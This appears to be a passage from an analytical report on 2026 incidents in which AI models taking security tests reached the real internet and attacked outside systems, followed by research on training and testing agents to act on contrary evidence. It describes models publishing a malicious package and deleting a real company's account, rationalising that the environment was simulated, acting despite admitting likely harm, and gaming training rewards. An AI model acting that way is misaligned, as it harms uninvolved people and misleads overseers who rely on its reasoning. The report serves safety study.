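Researchers planted the false results in those experiments. In 2026, Anthropic found four cases in which nobody had meant to mislead the agent. Its models were taking security tests and were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models broke into outsiders' systems despite plenty of evidence that the instructions were wrong.

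The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information called the flag. Each had a fictional scenario, such as an invented company. The instructions didn't list which systems were in scope, and the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products. An agent in such a test is told to attack, so whether it does harm depends heavily on whether it knows if it is in a simulation or on real systems.

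Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) described the first three cases. The company found the fourth in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) covers all four cases, which include seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

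The statement about internet access came from the instructions, not from a check of the actual connection. There was a lot of evidence against the statement, but much of it was ambiguous. Anthropic pointed out in July that designers of security tests often include realistic details, so a convincing company website doesn't by itself show that the company exists.

The four models were Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and a research model that Anthropic uses internally.

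| Model | How it read the evidence | How the run or attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Explained the signs away as parts of a simulation | The session timed out |
| Opus 4.7 | Accepted that the target was real but assumed it had permission | The target stopped responding |
| Research model | Tested the question, wrongly decided that the internet was a replica, and later recognised a real company | The model stopped |
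| Early Opus 4.6 | Took the systems it found for part of the exercise | The run used up its budget |

### The signs that Mythos 5 explained away

Mythos 5 reached the real internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900. Its plan for winning the exercise involved publishing a malicious software package in a public registry. At action 81 it noted that the registry's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82 it reasoned that using the real registry would be a real attack and not okay. But it then concluded that the internet was probably simulated, and it never seriously reopened the question.

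The July account gives two of the model's reasons. The model didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and the systems showed the year as 2026. The certificates and the date were genuine. A model's knowledge ends with its training data, so unfamiliar names and a later date than it expects are normal in real use and hardly evidence of a simulation.

The package was available for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. Mythos 5 assumed the scanners were scripted actors in the exercise. It entered one company's database using login details that the company's scanner had leaked.

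Anthropic tested whether the model could have read the evidence correctly by showing each tool output from the run, in isolation, to separate instances of Mythos 5 and asking whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. These instances labelled 79% of the outputs as real. During the run, the model had clearly called only three outputs (about 1%) signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the other 27%.

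The separate instances had to answer the question and the original model didn't, so the comparison is not quite fair, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Even when the original model took a position, it called fewer than 2% of the outputs real. A better defence of the original model is that it had read in its instructions that it was offline, which a rational agent would take into account.

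By Bayes' rule, though, enough independent evidence outweighs even a strong starting belief. Suppose the model had started with a 1 in 1,000 probability that it was on the real internet, then saw ten independent signs, each twice as likely there as in a simulation. Together, the signs would multiply the odds that it was on the real internet by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, making the two explanations about equally likely.

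In Mythos 5's defense, the signs weren't independent, since a good enough replica of the internet would produce all of them. But such a replica is less likely than a connection left open by mistake. One wrong setting can leave a connection open, while building working copies of a software registry, email providers, a payment company and security scanners for a single exercise would take an enormous amount of work.

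Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, although by then it had seen more evidence that it was on the real internet.

During the run, the software twice replaced older messages with a summary. The share jumped back to about 40% after the second summary but not after the first. The second result suggests that the model's own earlier text had helped sustain its belief, but the evidence is mixed.

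How the researchers asked also made a difference. Given the same evidence about the internet, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when they described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, and in 13% otherwise.

Sometimes the model conceded a small chance of harm, and the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took back the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when challenged, without any new evidence.

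Neither figure justified continuing. Under the earlier rule, even a 1% chance of hitting a real target is reason to pause if the harm would be more than 100 times as bad as the delay. Failing a security test does very little harm compared with the serious damage that spreading malicious software can do to strangers.

### Evidence that changed the words but not the actions

Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. Researchers cut the record at a chosen action, changed what the model had just read and let it continue for five turns while another Claude model simulated the tools.

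At action 67, the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When the researchers added signs of a real connection, such as genuine certificate details, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, whether the researchers added signs of a real system, signs of a fake one, or nothing. At action 58, before it had done any harm, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of replays across the three conditions. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at the real registry or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

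Okcu and colleagues found a similar problem in a small model, which detected a wall in its way but moved towards it anyway. Mythos 5 was far more capable and had much more room to reason, so neither advantage seems to remove the problem.

The result was very different when a line added to a tool's output stated that the machine at the other end was a live host on the public internet, not a replica. The model never continued with its original route for uploading the package, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

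A fairly innocent explanation is that the model may have needed evidence that distinguished a real target from a replica. A faithful replica could show realistic certificates, but it is less likely to carry a label saying that it isn't a replica. This explanation would excuse the model for being unsure, but not for what it did while unsure. In most of the replays with added signs at action 67, it had already written that the target might be real, and that should have been enough to stop it. An agent that stops only when it is certain will do harm in many cases where the evidence is strong but not conclusive.

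The researchers also tried having the user remind the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. They varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and its decision.

| Position of the reminder | Share of replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Last thing in context | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

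The wording was the same each time, so the model could understand and follow it. A few turns of its own activity weakened the effect. Anthropic calls this momentum and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model cases. If the effect keeps fading, a scope rule at the top of the instructions may do little after 1,000 actions. Software around the agent could instead repeat the rule before each risky action.

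### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the correct target without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. The model noted that this was a real website with real users, then downloaded their data and deleted an account.

The model correctly read the evidence that it was not in a simulation, but it took the similar name and its ability to reach the site as signs that it had permission. The site would have been just as reachable if someone had left the connection open by mistake. A working website should also have made the model doubt the instruction that said it was offline.

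When Anthropic stopped the transcript and asked the model whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. When asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. Asked to divide its probability among three explanations, it gave an average of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to it. A 25% chance of attacking an unconnected company is a strong reason to stop and ask.

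The researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system. The model conceded every time that it did not. But in replays without such questions, the model mentioned ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

More replays confirmed that permission was what mattered to this model. It engaged with the real site in about 69% of unaltered replays. Adding a registration record showing that the company had existed for years made no real difference (67%). A notice on the site prohibiting access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was only reading data. A firm note from the user that access was prohibited cut the rate to zero.

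Opus 4.7 attacked this company in four runs. During the attack, the model found accounts such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. Towards the end it wondered whether the exercise's creator had planted one of the users as the flag. Traces left by one misled agent can look to the next like confirmation that the site belongs to the exercise, but they aren't independent evidence, just as three dashboards that repeat one tool's status aren't.

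### A model that tested the question and got it wrong

The research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, ended up on the internet while looking for its assigned target, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model did investigate whether the internet was real, using roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments models read and write) on tests and deliberation. A certificate authority exactly matched the published details of the genuine one, but a well-known public file store seemed to be missing and some replies came back suspiciously fast. The model decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

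The certificate should have been treated as strong evidence that the website was real, because copying a website's pages is much easier than forging a certificate from a genuine authority. Fast replies might suggest a replica, but they are weaker evidence because real websites often keep copies of their pages close to their users.

In its reasoning during this period, the model described 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real internet, 38% as pointing to a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. A separate instance that saw each piece in isolation judged that 66% pointed to a real internet. The gap between 31% and 66% is much smaller than the gap in Mythos 5's case, but the two aren't strictly comparable because this one covers only a period in which the model was actively debating the question. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model reached the same wrong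 conclusion 75% of the time.

The model then assumed neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and broke into one. About 600 actions after its tests, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

In July, Anthropic described stopping like this as the behaviour it most wanted to see, and cautiously treated it as a hopeful sign because this was the newest of the three models. The September replays suggest that the outcome was partly luck. When replayed from the point where it had originally stopped, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, so the evidence had some influence. When they wrote into the model's reasoning that the situation was real, it stopped every time.

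If every ten further actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if the model had already explained away the company's name once, it might keep doing so indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, a company whose systems are under attack can't rely on the model eventually stopping.

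This model was at least more open about its errors than Mythos 5. The researchers told it that it had accepted signs of a simulation and explained away signs of a real system, and asked whether that was biased. It admitted some bias in every answer, admitted it fully in 60%, and in 28% also changed its conclusion to say that the internet was real. The question was leading, so these admissions are weaker evidence than they seem. Still, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 about bias right after it decided to publish the package, it admitted bias only about 23% of the time.

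Stating a principle didn't reliably change the model's behaviour either. When asked whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 cases. In 210 of those 225, it continued with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing what it did.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

In other replays, the researchers gave the research model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model attacked none of the real targets, but it always began searching for other targets that might be simulated. The task had no solution by then, and the model had no way to end it.

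Anthropic therefore revised the instructions to let the model end the task with a command if it believed the environment had failed and gave a valid reason. The instructions also promised that the model wouldn't lose anything by doing so. When replays started from the point where the model found its target gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When they started from the later point where it had deliberated about the internet, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays. Anthropic introduced the command and the promise together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. But the exit worked much better before the model had worked out a theory that let it continue.

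The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by creating a conflict between two network addresses. It realised that the task was now impossible and used a command to abort, but the command failed because of another configuration error. Seven later attempts to give up also failed. The model then looked for other routes, found a machine that belonged to an outsider and broke into it.

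Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as a simulation. It treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and considered in about 1% that they might belong to someone unrelated. When asked, it always claimed to have authorisation. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others and ran no replays of it, but is less worried about it because the model tried to stop. The broken command doesn't excuse the break-in, since the model could have limited itself to harmless actions until its budget ran out.

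An agent can use a conservative default only if the software around it provides one that works. Developers can test an abort command in minutes, but biased reasoning is much harder to find and fix.

### How other models responded

Anthropic also put newer models at the decision points in these records and sampled their next turn. When Mythos 5's decision to publish the package was replayed, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, its successor Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Opus 5 every time. At the point where the research model began engaging its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. Newer models were generally better, but not in every situation. One turn in another model's record is also a poor guide to what a model would do in a long run of its own, so Anthropic built simulated replications, which a later section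 describes.

Another incident makes it harder to blame everything on a false statement about internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security challenge 122 times with several models and reported that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its normal practice at the time.

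In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project that a real person maintained. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation with simulated tools. Partway through a long task, the model reads a summary of earlier work. They edited this summary to include as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

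When asked after about four such edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack to the summary, and it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. As in Anthropic's replays, an explicit statement worked far better than evidence, but here even the statement sometimes failed.

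Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, often attacked in situations where they had said that doing so would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the exception, possibly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. The finding also depends partly on the question asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap, all of them Claude models.

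Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Human programmers who use Claude have such files too, so the file has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and shouldn't have changed the model's view.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. All 15 supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers saw none for the opposite view. Carelessness alone should produce mistakes in both directions, so this points to bias. Part of the imbalance may arise because the maintainer really was a person, so models didn't need bad arguments to reach the true conclusion.

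### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. It argued that the models had instructions to capture a flag and a false assurance that they were offline, so it was arguably reasonable for them to assume that what they found was simulated. The company had begun its review only a week earlier and relied mainly on the models' written reasoning.

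By September, Anthropic thought that the models' reasoning was biased towards calling the internet simulated. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed from what Claude said. In effect, the company had used the models' reasoning as a monitor and accepted its report that nothing was wrong. The experiments that changed Anthropic's mind compared this reasoning with, for example, how separate instances judged the same evidence or what the model did when the evidence changed.

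Anthropic now describes two faults: biased reasoning and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when that could do harm. Opus 4.7 is a clear case of recklessness because it attacked a company it knew was real, which the July explanation never accounted for well. Mythos 5 showed both faults, and it reasoned in nearly the opposite way to how Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to reason before concluding that a situation isn't real. A model's reasoning could also mislead an overseer that reads it to check the model's behaviour, if the model argues persuasively that nothing real is at stake.

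The July explanation still accounts for part of what happened. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been properly isolated. The false statement explains why the models initially expected a simulation, but not why Mythos 5 kept to that view for more than 1,800 actions. Anthropic also looked for causes in the models' training, which the next section covers.

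It remains unclear whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. Anthropic tried to answer this with a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated (19%), the description indicated that the environment was real. When the model answered questions by saying its actions were harmless, about 4% of those answers produced stable signs of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic considers these results inconclusive. The tool can produce false descriptions, and a model writing an argument for continuing is building a justification whether or not it is sincere.

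Seven runs by four models on different tasks are also too few to rank the models. Other models graded most of the outputs, and Anthropic's staff couldn't check them all. Anthropic is therefore more confident in comparisons between conditions, such as 90% against 40% for the scope reminder, than in any single rate. Most replays started from a record in which the model had already begun to misbehave, which may have made further misbehaviour more likely.

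Anthropic was investigating its own products, although it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. UK AISI's findings agree with Anthropic's on the main points, but the two organisations shared and discussed their results as they worked. METR's review should be a more independent check. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts and employees for eight weeks, which the two can extend, and UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

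METR had not published findings on the incidents by early December 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not the incidents. Anthropic had the right to redact that report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If similar terms apply to the review of the incidents, readers may again have to take some of METR's conclusions on trust.

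## Training agents to act on contrary evidence

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning (RL). An agent attempts tasks in training environments, which are often simulations with their own tools, and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat the choices it made in high-scoring attempts. After the incidents in its security tests, Anthropic searched its RL training for the source of its models' biased reasoning. It found no single cause, but it found a type of training that seems to help.

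### What a reward for finishing teaches

Suppose a training version of the database migration gives 1 point for a finished job with every record intact and 0 for anything else. The agent has seen the 60 GB figure, and the chance that the copy failed is 16%. Deleting the old database scores 0.84 points on average, while stopping to ask scores 0. Deleting would still score better if the chance of failure were 90%. The earlier rule's loss L is zero here, because a ruined database scores the same as a pause. After thousands of such tasks, an agent can learn to carry on when the evidence is ambiguous.

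Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training environments where a model can cheat, or can't succeed without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks. It later trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulated tests, that model broke out of its sealed system and attacked other systems. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested in the same way behaved as badly.

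The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can make a model reckless. It is less clear whether rewards also produced the biased reasoning. Anthropic had a model search RL records for episodes in which an agent recognised a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and then broke the constraint. This happened in about 2% to 4% of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. The most common argument, in 42% of the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, was that the tests wouldn't check for the violation.

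If the rewards directly encouraged such arguments, the arguments should have become more common during training. In all five models Anthropic examined, the share stayed roughly level or fell, so the company concluded that its environments probably don't directly encourage biased reasoning. But the share would also stay level if some environments encouraged such arguments and others discouraged them, so the incentive problem may still be part of the explanation.

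### Learning that surroundings are usually fake

An agent trained in simulations can also learn to assume that whatever it sees is simulated. The assumption is nearly always true in training, so nothing corrects it. Anthropic thinks its models may lean towards the same assumption whenever they are unsure.

In about 1 in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes came from tasks in which the model used websites and applications through a screen. Some of these tasks had flaws that made the intended solution impossible, so the model tried others. It guessed passwords, made up data, and in one case paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card.

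Mythos 5 was right that these websites were fake, so a reward for accurate beliefs wouldn't have discouraged this behaviour. It wrongly concluded that this made harmful actions acceptable, which is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell a simulation from reality. In these computer tasks, the behaviour fell from 0.65% of episodes to 0.14% over Mythos 5's training. Anthropic doesn't know why Mythos 5 used this reasoning more often than most of its other recent models, or whether it led to the incident.

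Developers can also make an agent's behaviour depend less on what it believes about its surroundings. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone leaves the connection open, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies.

### Rewarding an agent for stopping

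Anthropic's main remedy is to train agents on tasks where stopping is the right answer. The developer takes an ordinary task that the agent can do, such as copying 40 tables to a new database, and makes it impossible with a legitimate blocker, such as withdrawing permission to read the orders table. The developer still asks for the whole job. The agent gets the reward only if it accepts that it can't finish and doesn't try to get around the blocker. If it uses an administrator's password that it found in a settings file, it gets no reward, even if it copies every table.

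An agent trained only on impossible tasks would learn to give up immediately, so training has to include plenty of solvable ones. The size of the reward for stopping also matters. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) studies a simpler case, in which a model can abandon a reasoning problem partway through for a fixed reward r, and uses r to control how often the model stops. If continuing earns 1 point with probability q, stopping has the higher expected reward when q is less than r. With r at 0.3, the model should continue if its chance of success is at least 30%, and raising r to 0.8 raises that threshold to 80%.

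A developer can build the cost rule into the training by adding a penalty for harm to the same arithmetic. Suppose the database agent earns r points for stopping and 1 point for deleting after a sound copy, and loses H points for deleting after a failed one. If p is the chance that the copy failed, deleting earns (1 − p) − p × H points on average. With r at 0.5 and no penalty, deleting earns more than stopping when p is below 50%. With a penalty of 4 points, the threshold falls to 10%, so the agent should stop when p is 16%.

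Anthropic's environments avoid one weakness of a fixed reward, because an agent gets no reward for giving up on a task it could have finished. The developer added the blockers, so it knows which tasks are impossible. An agent can still justify stopping with bad reasoning. In 18.6% of the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, the model had invented an excuse to give up.

Agents can also learn to game rewards for good reporting. Anthropic undid three days of Mythos Preview's training in February 2026, partly because the model had learned to game a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. An agent that attaches a warning to everything would soon cause alarm fatigue.

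### The comparison with Mythos 5

To measure biased reasoning, Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios with its automated auditor, a model that sets up situations to draw out bad behaviour. In some, the agent had a narrow task, such as a security exercise, and had a chance to publish a malicious software package or attack machines outside the permitted network as part of it. Another model then graded the agent's reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Severe cases included the argument that publishing a package to a registry isn't really "attacking" it. Staff who read individual transcripts thought the grades were about right.

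Anthropic took a version of the model from partway through RL and compared two ways of continuing its training. One led to the released Mythos 5, and the other included more of the environments that teach appropriate limits.

| Version | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 5.2 | 6 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Version with more of these environments | 2.8 | 2 |

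The released model also improved on the starting point, by 1.1 points, so the extra environments account for at most the remaining difference of about 1.3 points. Even that is uncertain, because the comparison involves only one model of each kind, and the training of the released Mythos 5 also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which could push a model towards carrying on.

Biased reasoning can also fall for reasons that Anthropic doesn't fully understand. Opus 5's average score for it fell from about 4.4 early in RL to 1.7 at the end, although Anthropic wasn't tracking the behaviour closely at the time. Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, scored about 2.4. Anthropic suspects that better environments explain the recent improvement, and the comparison gives this some support.

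The scenarios tested how a model reasons about a limit or about signs that a target is real. In the database case, nothing blocks the deletion, and the only sign of trouble is a figure of 60 GB in a list. An agent that has learned to stop when it is denied permission may still overlook that figure.

### Why Anthropic left the environments out

Anthropic had early versions of a few of these environments when it trained Mythos 5. It was unsure of their quality, and it had little evidence that they would help and weak evidence of side effects, such as making the model lazier. So it trained one version of Mythos 5 with the environments and another without them. The version without them also had the penalty for unnecessary questions.

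The version without the environments did slightly worse on the alignment tests Anthropic used at the time, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic expected customers to agree and released it as Mythos 5.

After further experiments, Anthropic is "reasonably confident" that leaving the environments out was a mistake. It no longer thinks the environments were particularly responsible for the laziness, and believes removing them probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour. The original decision was understandable given those test results, but the tests didn't cover an impossible security exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real or simulated, where the difference might have shown.

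Comparisons like this one tend to favour the more persistent model. Employees notice needless questions within a day, but serious mistakes are rare. Suppose one version causes serious harm in 1 of 5,000 jobs and another in 1 of 10,000. If employees try each version on 1,000 jobs, they have about a 74% chance of seeing no serious harm from either. They would then choose the one that asks fewer questions, even though it might cause serious harm twice as often.

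### Training on tool errors

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained four open models to recover from tool failures. They started from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, cut each failed run at its first error, and had GPT-5 write a continuation in which the agent diagnosed the problem, then retried, switched tools or stopped with an explanation. This produced more than 50,000 example runs. About 80% contained failures, and the rest were error-free to preserve the models' ordinary skills. The researchers trained the models to imitate these examples, with extra weight on the recovery steps.

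While working, the trained agent can also consult a catalogue of more than 55 failures and their remedies. If a server returns an overload error, the agent waits and tries again at increasing intervals. If the server refuses permission, the agent stops and reports the refusal.

The abstract of *PALADIN* reports that the share of failures from which an agent recovered rose from 23.75% to 89.86%. The results table gives the second figure as 89.68% and identifies the model as Gemma-3 12B. The share of failures after which the model falsely claimed success fell from 71% to about 17%.

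Training accounts for only part of this gain. Without the catalogue, the trained Gemma model recovered from 61.4% of failures. A comparison agent without the training, but with a critic model that could look up stored remedies, recovered from 76.34%. GPT-5 wrote the examples, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the trained models may have scored well partly by writing in a way that GPT-5 rates highly.

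The method may do much less for silent failures, because the agent looks up a remedy only after it detects an error. The message "copy completed" matches nothing in the catalogue. The benchmark measures recovery "after explicit failures", and Kraishan found that agents respond mainly to error messages and often miss wrong content. If nearly every fault in training comes with a message, an agent could learn that no message means no fault.

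*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) supports this concern. Agents confidently made up an answer in 6% to 26% of runs with a tool fault. They had accepted the bad data when they first saw it, before any retry, so training in how to retry wouldn't help at that point. An overseer that checked the tools' outputs and told the agent what to correct reduced the problem.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, teach recovery differently. They rewind a failed run to just before its first mistake, give the agent a written hint and let it continue. If a program confirms that the agent completed the task, they keep the new run but delete the hint, so the model learns to recover without one. They based their artificial faults on 24,510 real error returns, so this method also mostly covers failures that return an error.

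Training for recovery can make an agent more persistent without making it more accurate. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), RL with randomised tool faults cut failures after temporary errors from 808 to 702. Cases where the agent gave up without calling a tool fell from about 380 to about 240, but cases where it made a wrong call rose from about 428 to about 462. Persistence is useful after a timeout, but it contributed to Anthropic's incidents.

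### Practice with silent faults

In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) included silent faults in RL. Three of their nine types of fault return partial, outdated or wrong data without an error message, and the other six produce one. In some episodes the agent could succeed by retrying, in others it had to switch tools, and in the rest it could not succeed.

The main model, Qwen3-4B, completed 64.3% of customer-service tasks when its tools worked and 20.1% when they failed often. RL raised its success rate with frequent faults to 26.4%. Without RL, giving the model notes on which remedies had worked for each tool and error raised that rate to 36.9%. RL and the notes together raised it to 40.8%, and the model still completed 63.9% of tasks when its tools worked, almost the same as before. The notes helped most with several kinds of error that the tools announced, while RL added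 more for wrong data and for login and format errors. This is modest evidence that practice with silent faults helps.

Chen and colleagues gave no reward for stopping correctly on impossible tasks, because they feared the agent would learn to stop too soon. Anthropic once had a similar worry and now thinks it was largely unfounded. But Anthropic was training much larger models, so a small model might still learn to stop too soon.

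Adding faults can also make training less stable. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a small model coped with occasional error messages during RL, but learned more slowly and erratically when 10% of tool calls failed.

### Remedies for false tool results

Yang and colleagues tried several remedies for the high adoption rates in their experiments. The simplest was to add an instruction telling agents to compare tool results with what they already knew, to verify conflicting results with more tool calls, or to disclose conflicts to the user. The table gives the adoption rate without an added instruction and the change in percentage points with each instruction. The number after each slash is the change in accuracy when the tool was right. All figures are averages over six models.

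| Tool | Adoption rate, no extra instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.4% | −7.8 / −3.3 | −5.4 / 0.0 | −3.4 / −0.9 |
| Sub-agent | 39.0% | −9.7 / −4.4 | −3.8 / +1.8 | −1.0 / −1.7 |
| Code executor | 40.2% | −9.0 / +0.2 | −9.8 / +0.1 | −1.6 / +0.1 |

For web search, the instruction to compare reduced the adoption rate for false answers by 7.8 points, but it also reduced accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were right. Even if every avoided false answer became a correct one, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of searches were misleading. The instruction to verify did not reduce accuracy, so it is the better default, although agents given it still adopted 70% of the false search answers. Its effect varied widely between models. With the code executor, it reduced GPT-5.4 nano's adoption rate by 29 points but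 hardly changed Gemma-4-31B's.

Yang and colleagues also attached reliability labels to false search results and told agents to consider them. Agents adopted 70.3% of the results labelled "Low" and 74.9% of those labelled "High". With numerical labels, they adopted 71.5% at a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95, a difference that chance could explain. An agent that took 0.10 literally would expect a source with that label to be wrong nine times out of ten. The test used only false results, so it doesn't show whether a low label also makes agents reject correct ones.

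Further training helped little. Yang and colleagues trained three open models on examples that included agents resisting false search results. Adoption of false results fell from 83.1% to 78.6% for Qwen3-30B but rose for the other two models, and all three became less accurate when the search results were correct. Training on pairs of responses, with the resistant one marked as better, lowered adoption in all three models. The largest drop, 4.7 points for Qwen3-30B, came with a 1.7-point loss in accuracy. RL that rewarded correct answers preserved accuracy better but lowered adoption only for Qwen3-30B.

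That RL training may have had the incentive problem described at the start of this section. If only correct answers are rewarded, an agent that says it can't tell which source is right gets no more reward than one that repeats the false answer. Training could instead reward accurate confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search makes agents severely overconfident, while running code can make their confidence more accurate. Agents trained to be better calibrated with a controlled local search tool stayed better calibrated on noisier web searches. Such an agent could at least tell the user that its answer is doubtful.

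The last remedy changed the models' internal activity. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of three models just after the code executor returned its first result. The classifiers distinguished correct results from altered ones almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.993). The models therefore seem to have information about the fault that they don't use, though the classifiers may have learned to recognise only this kind of alteration, which often reversed a number's sign.

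Yang and colleagues then tried activation steering, which meant calculating the average difference in the models' activity between altered and correct results and adding it to their activity while they worked. Mild steering made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer false results and give more correct answers, without becoming less accurate when the tool was right. The other two models also adopted fewer false results, but their accuracy hardly improved. The strongest steering made all three less accurate even when the tool was right.

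For the database agent, a developer could combine silent faults with a reward for stopping. The training tasks would come in pairs that look the same at first, with an 80 GB original, a 60 GB copy and a success message in both. In one task, the missing 20 GB is dead rows, and the agent earns the reward by deleting the old database. In the other, customers' orders are missing, and the agent earns the reward by keeping the old database and reporting the missing orders. Always deleting or always stopping would earn only half the reward, so the agent would have to learn to count the rows.

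## Testing whether agents handle conflicting signals well

The two look-alike migrations that could train the database agent could also test it, as long as the test uses databases the agent hasn't trained on.

### A fault and its matched case

The tester chooses a monitor, here the copying tool's success message, and injects a fault that the monitor doesn't detect. For example, the test software could remove 212,000 rows from the new orders table while the tool still reports success. The test also needs contrary evidence that the agent would have reason to see, such as two mismatched sizes in a list it reads to check a name. If the only sign of trouble is in a log that even a careful administrator wouldn't open, we learn little about the agent from a failure. If a tool prints "WARNING: ROWS MISSING", the fault is no longer silent.

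In the matched case, the message and the database sizes are the same as in the other case, but dead rows account for the entire size difference between the databases, so the agent should delete the old one. A test needs both cases because a very simple agent can score perfectly on either one alone.

| Agent | Stops when rows are missing | Deletes when the copy is complete | Gets both cases right |
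|---|---|---|---|
| Always deletes | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always stops | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Counts rows, then decides | 99% | 99% | 98% |

The last row uses the earlier assumption that a row count is right 99% of the time. If an agent stops with probability s when the copy failed and probability f when the copy is sound, it gets both cases right with probability s × (1 − f), assuming the two runs are independent. An agent that can't tell the cases apart has s = f, so it gets both right at most 25% of the time.

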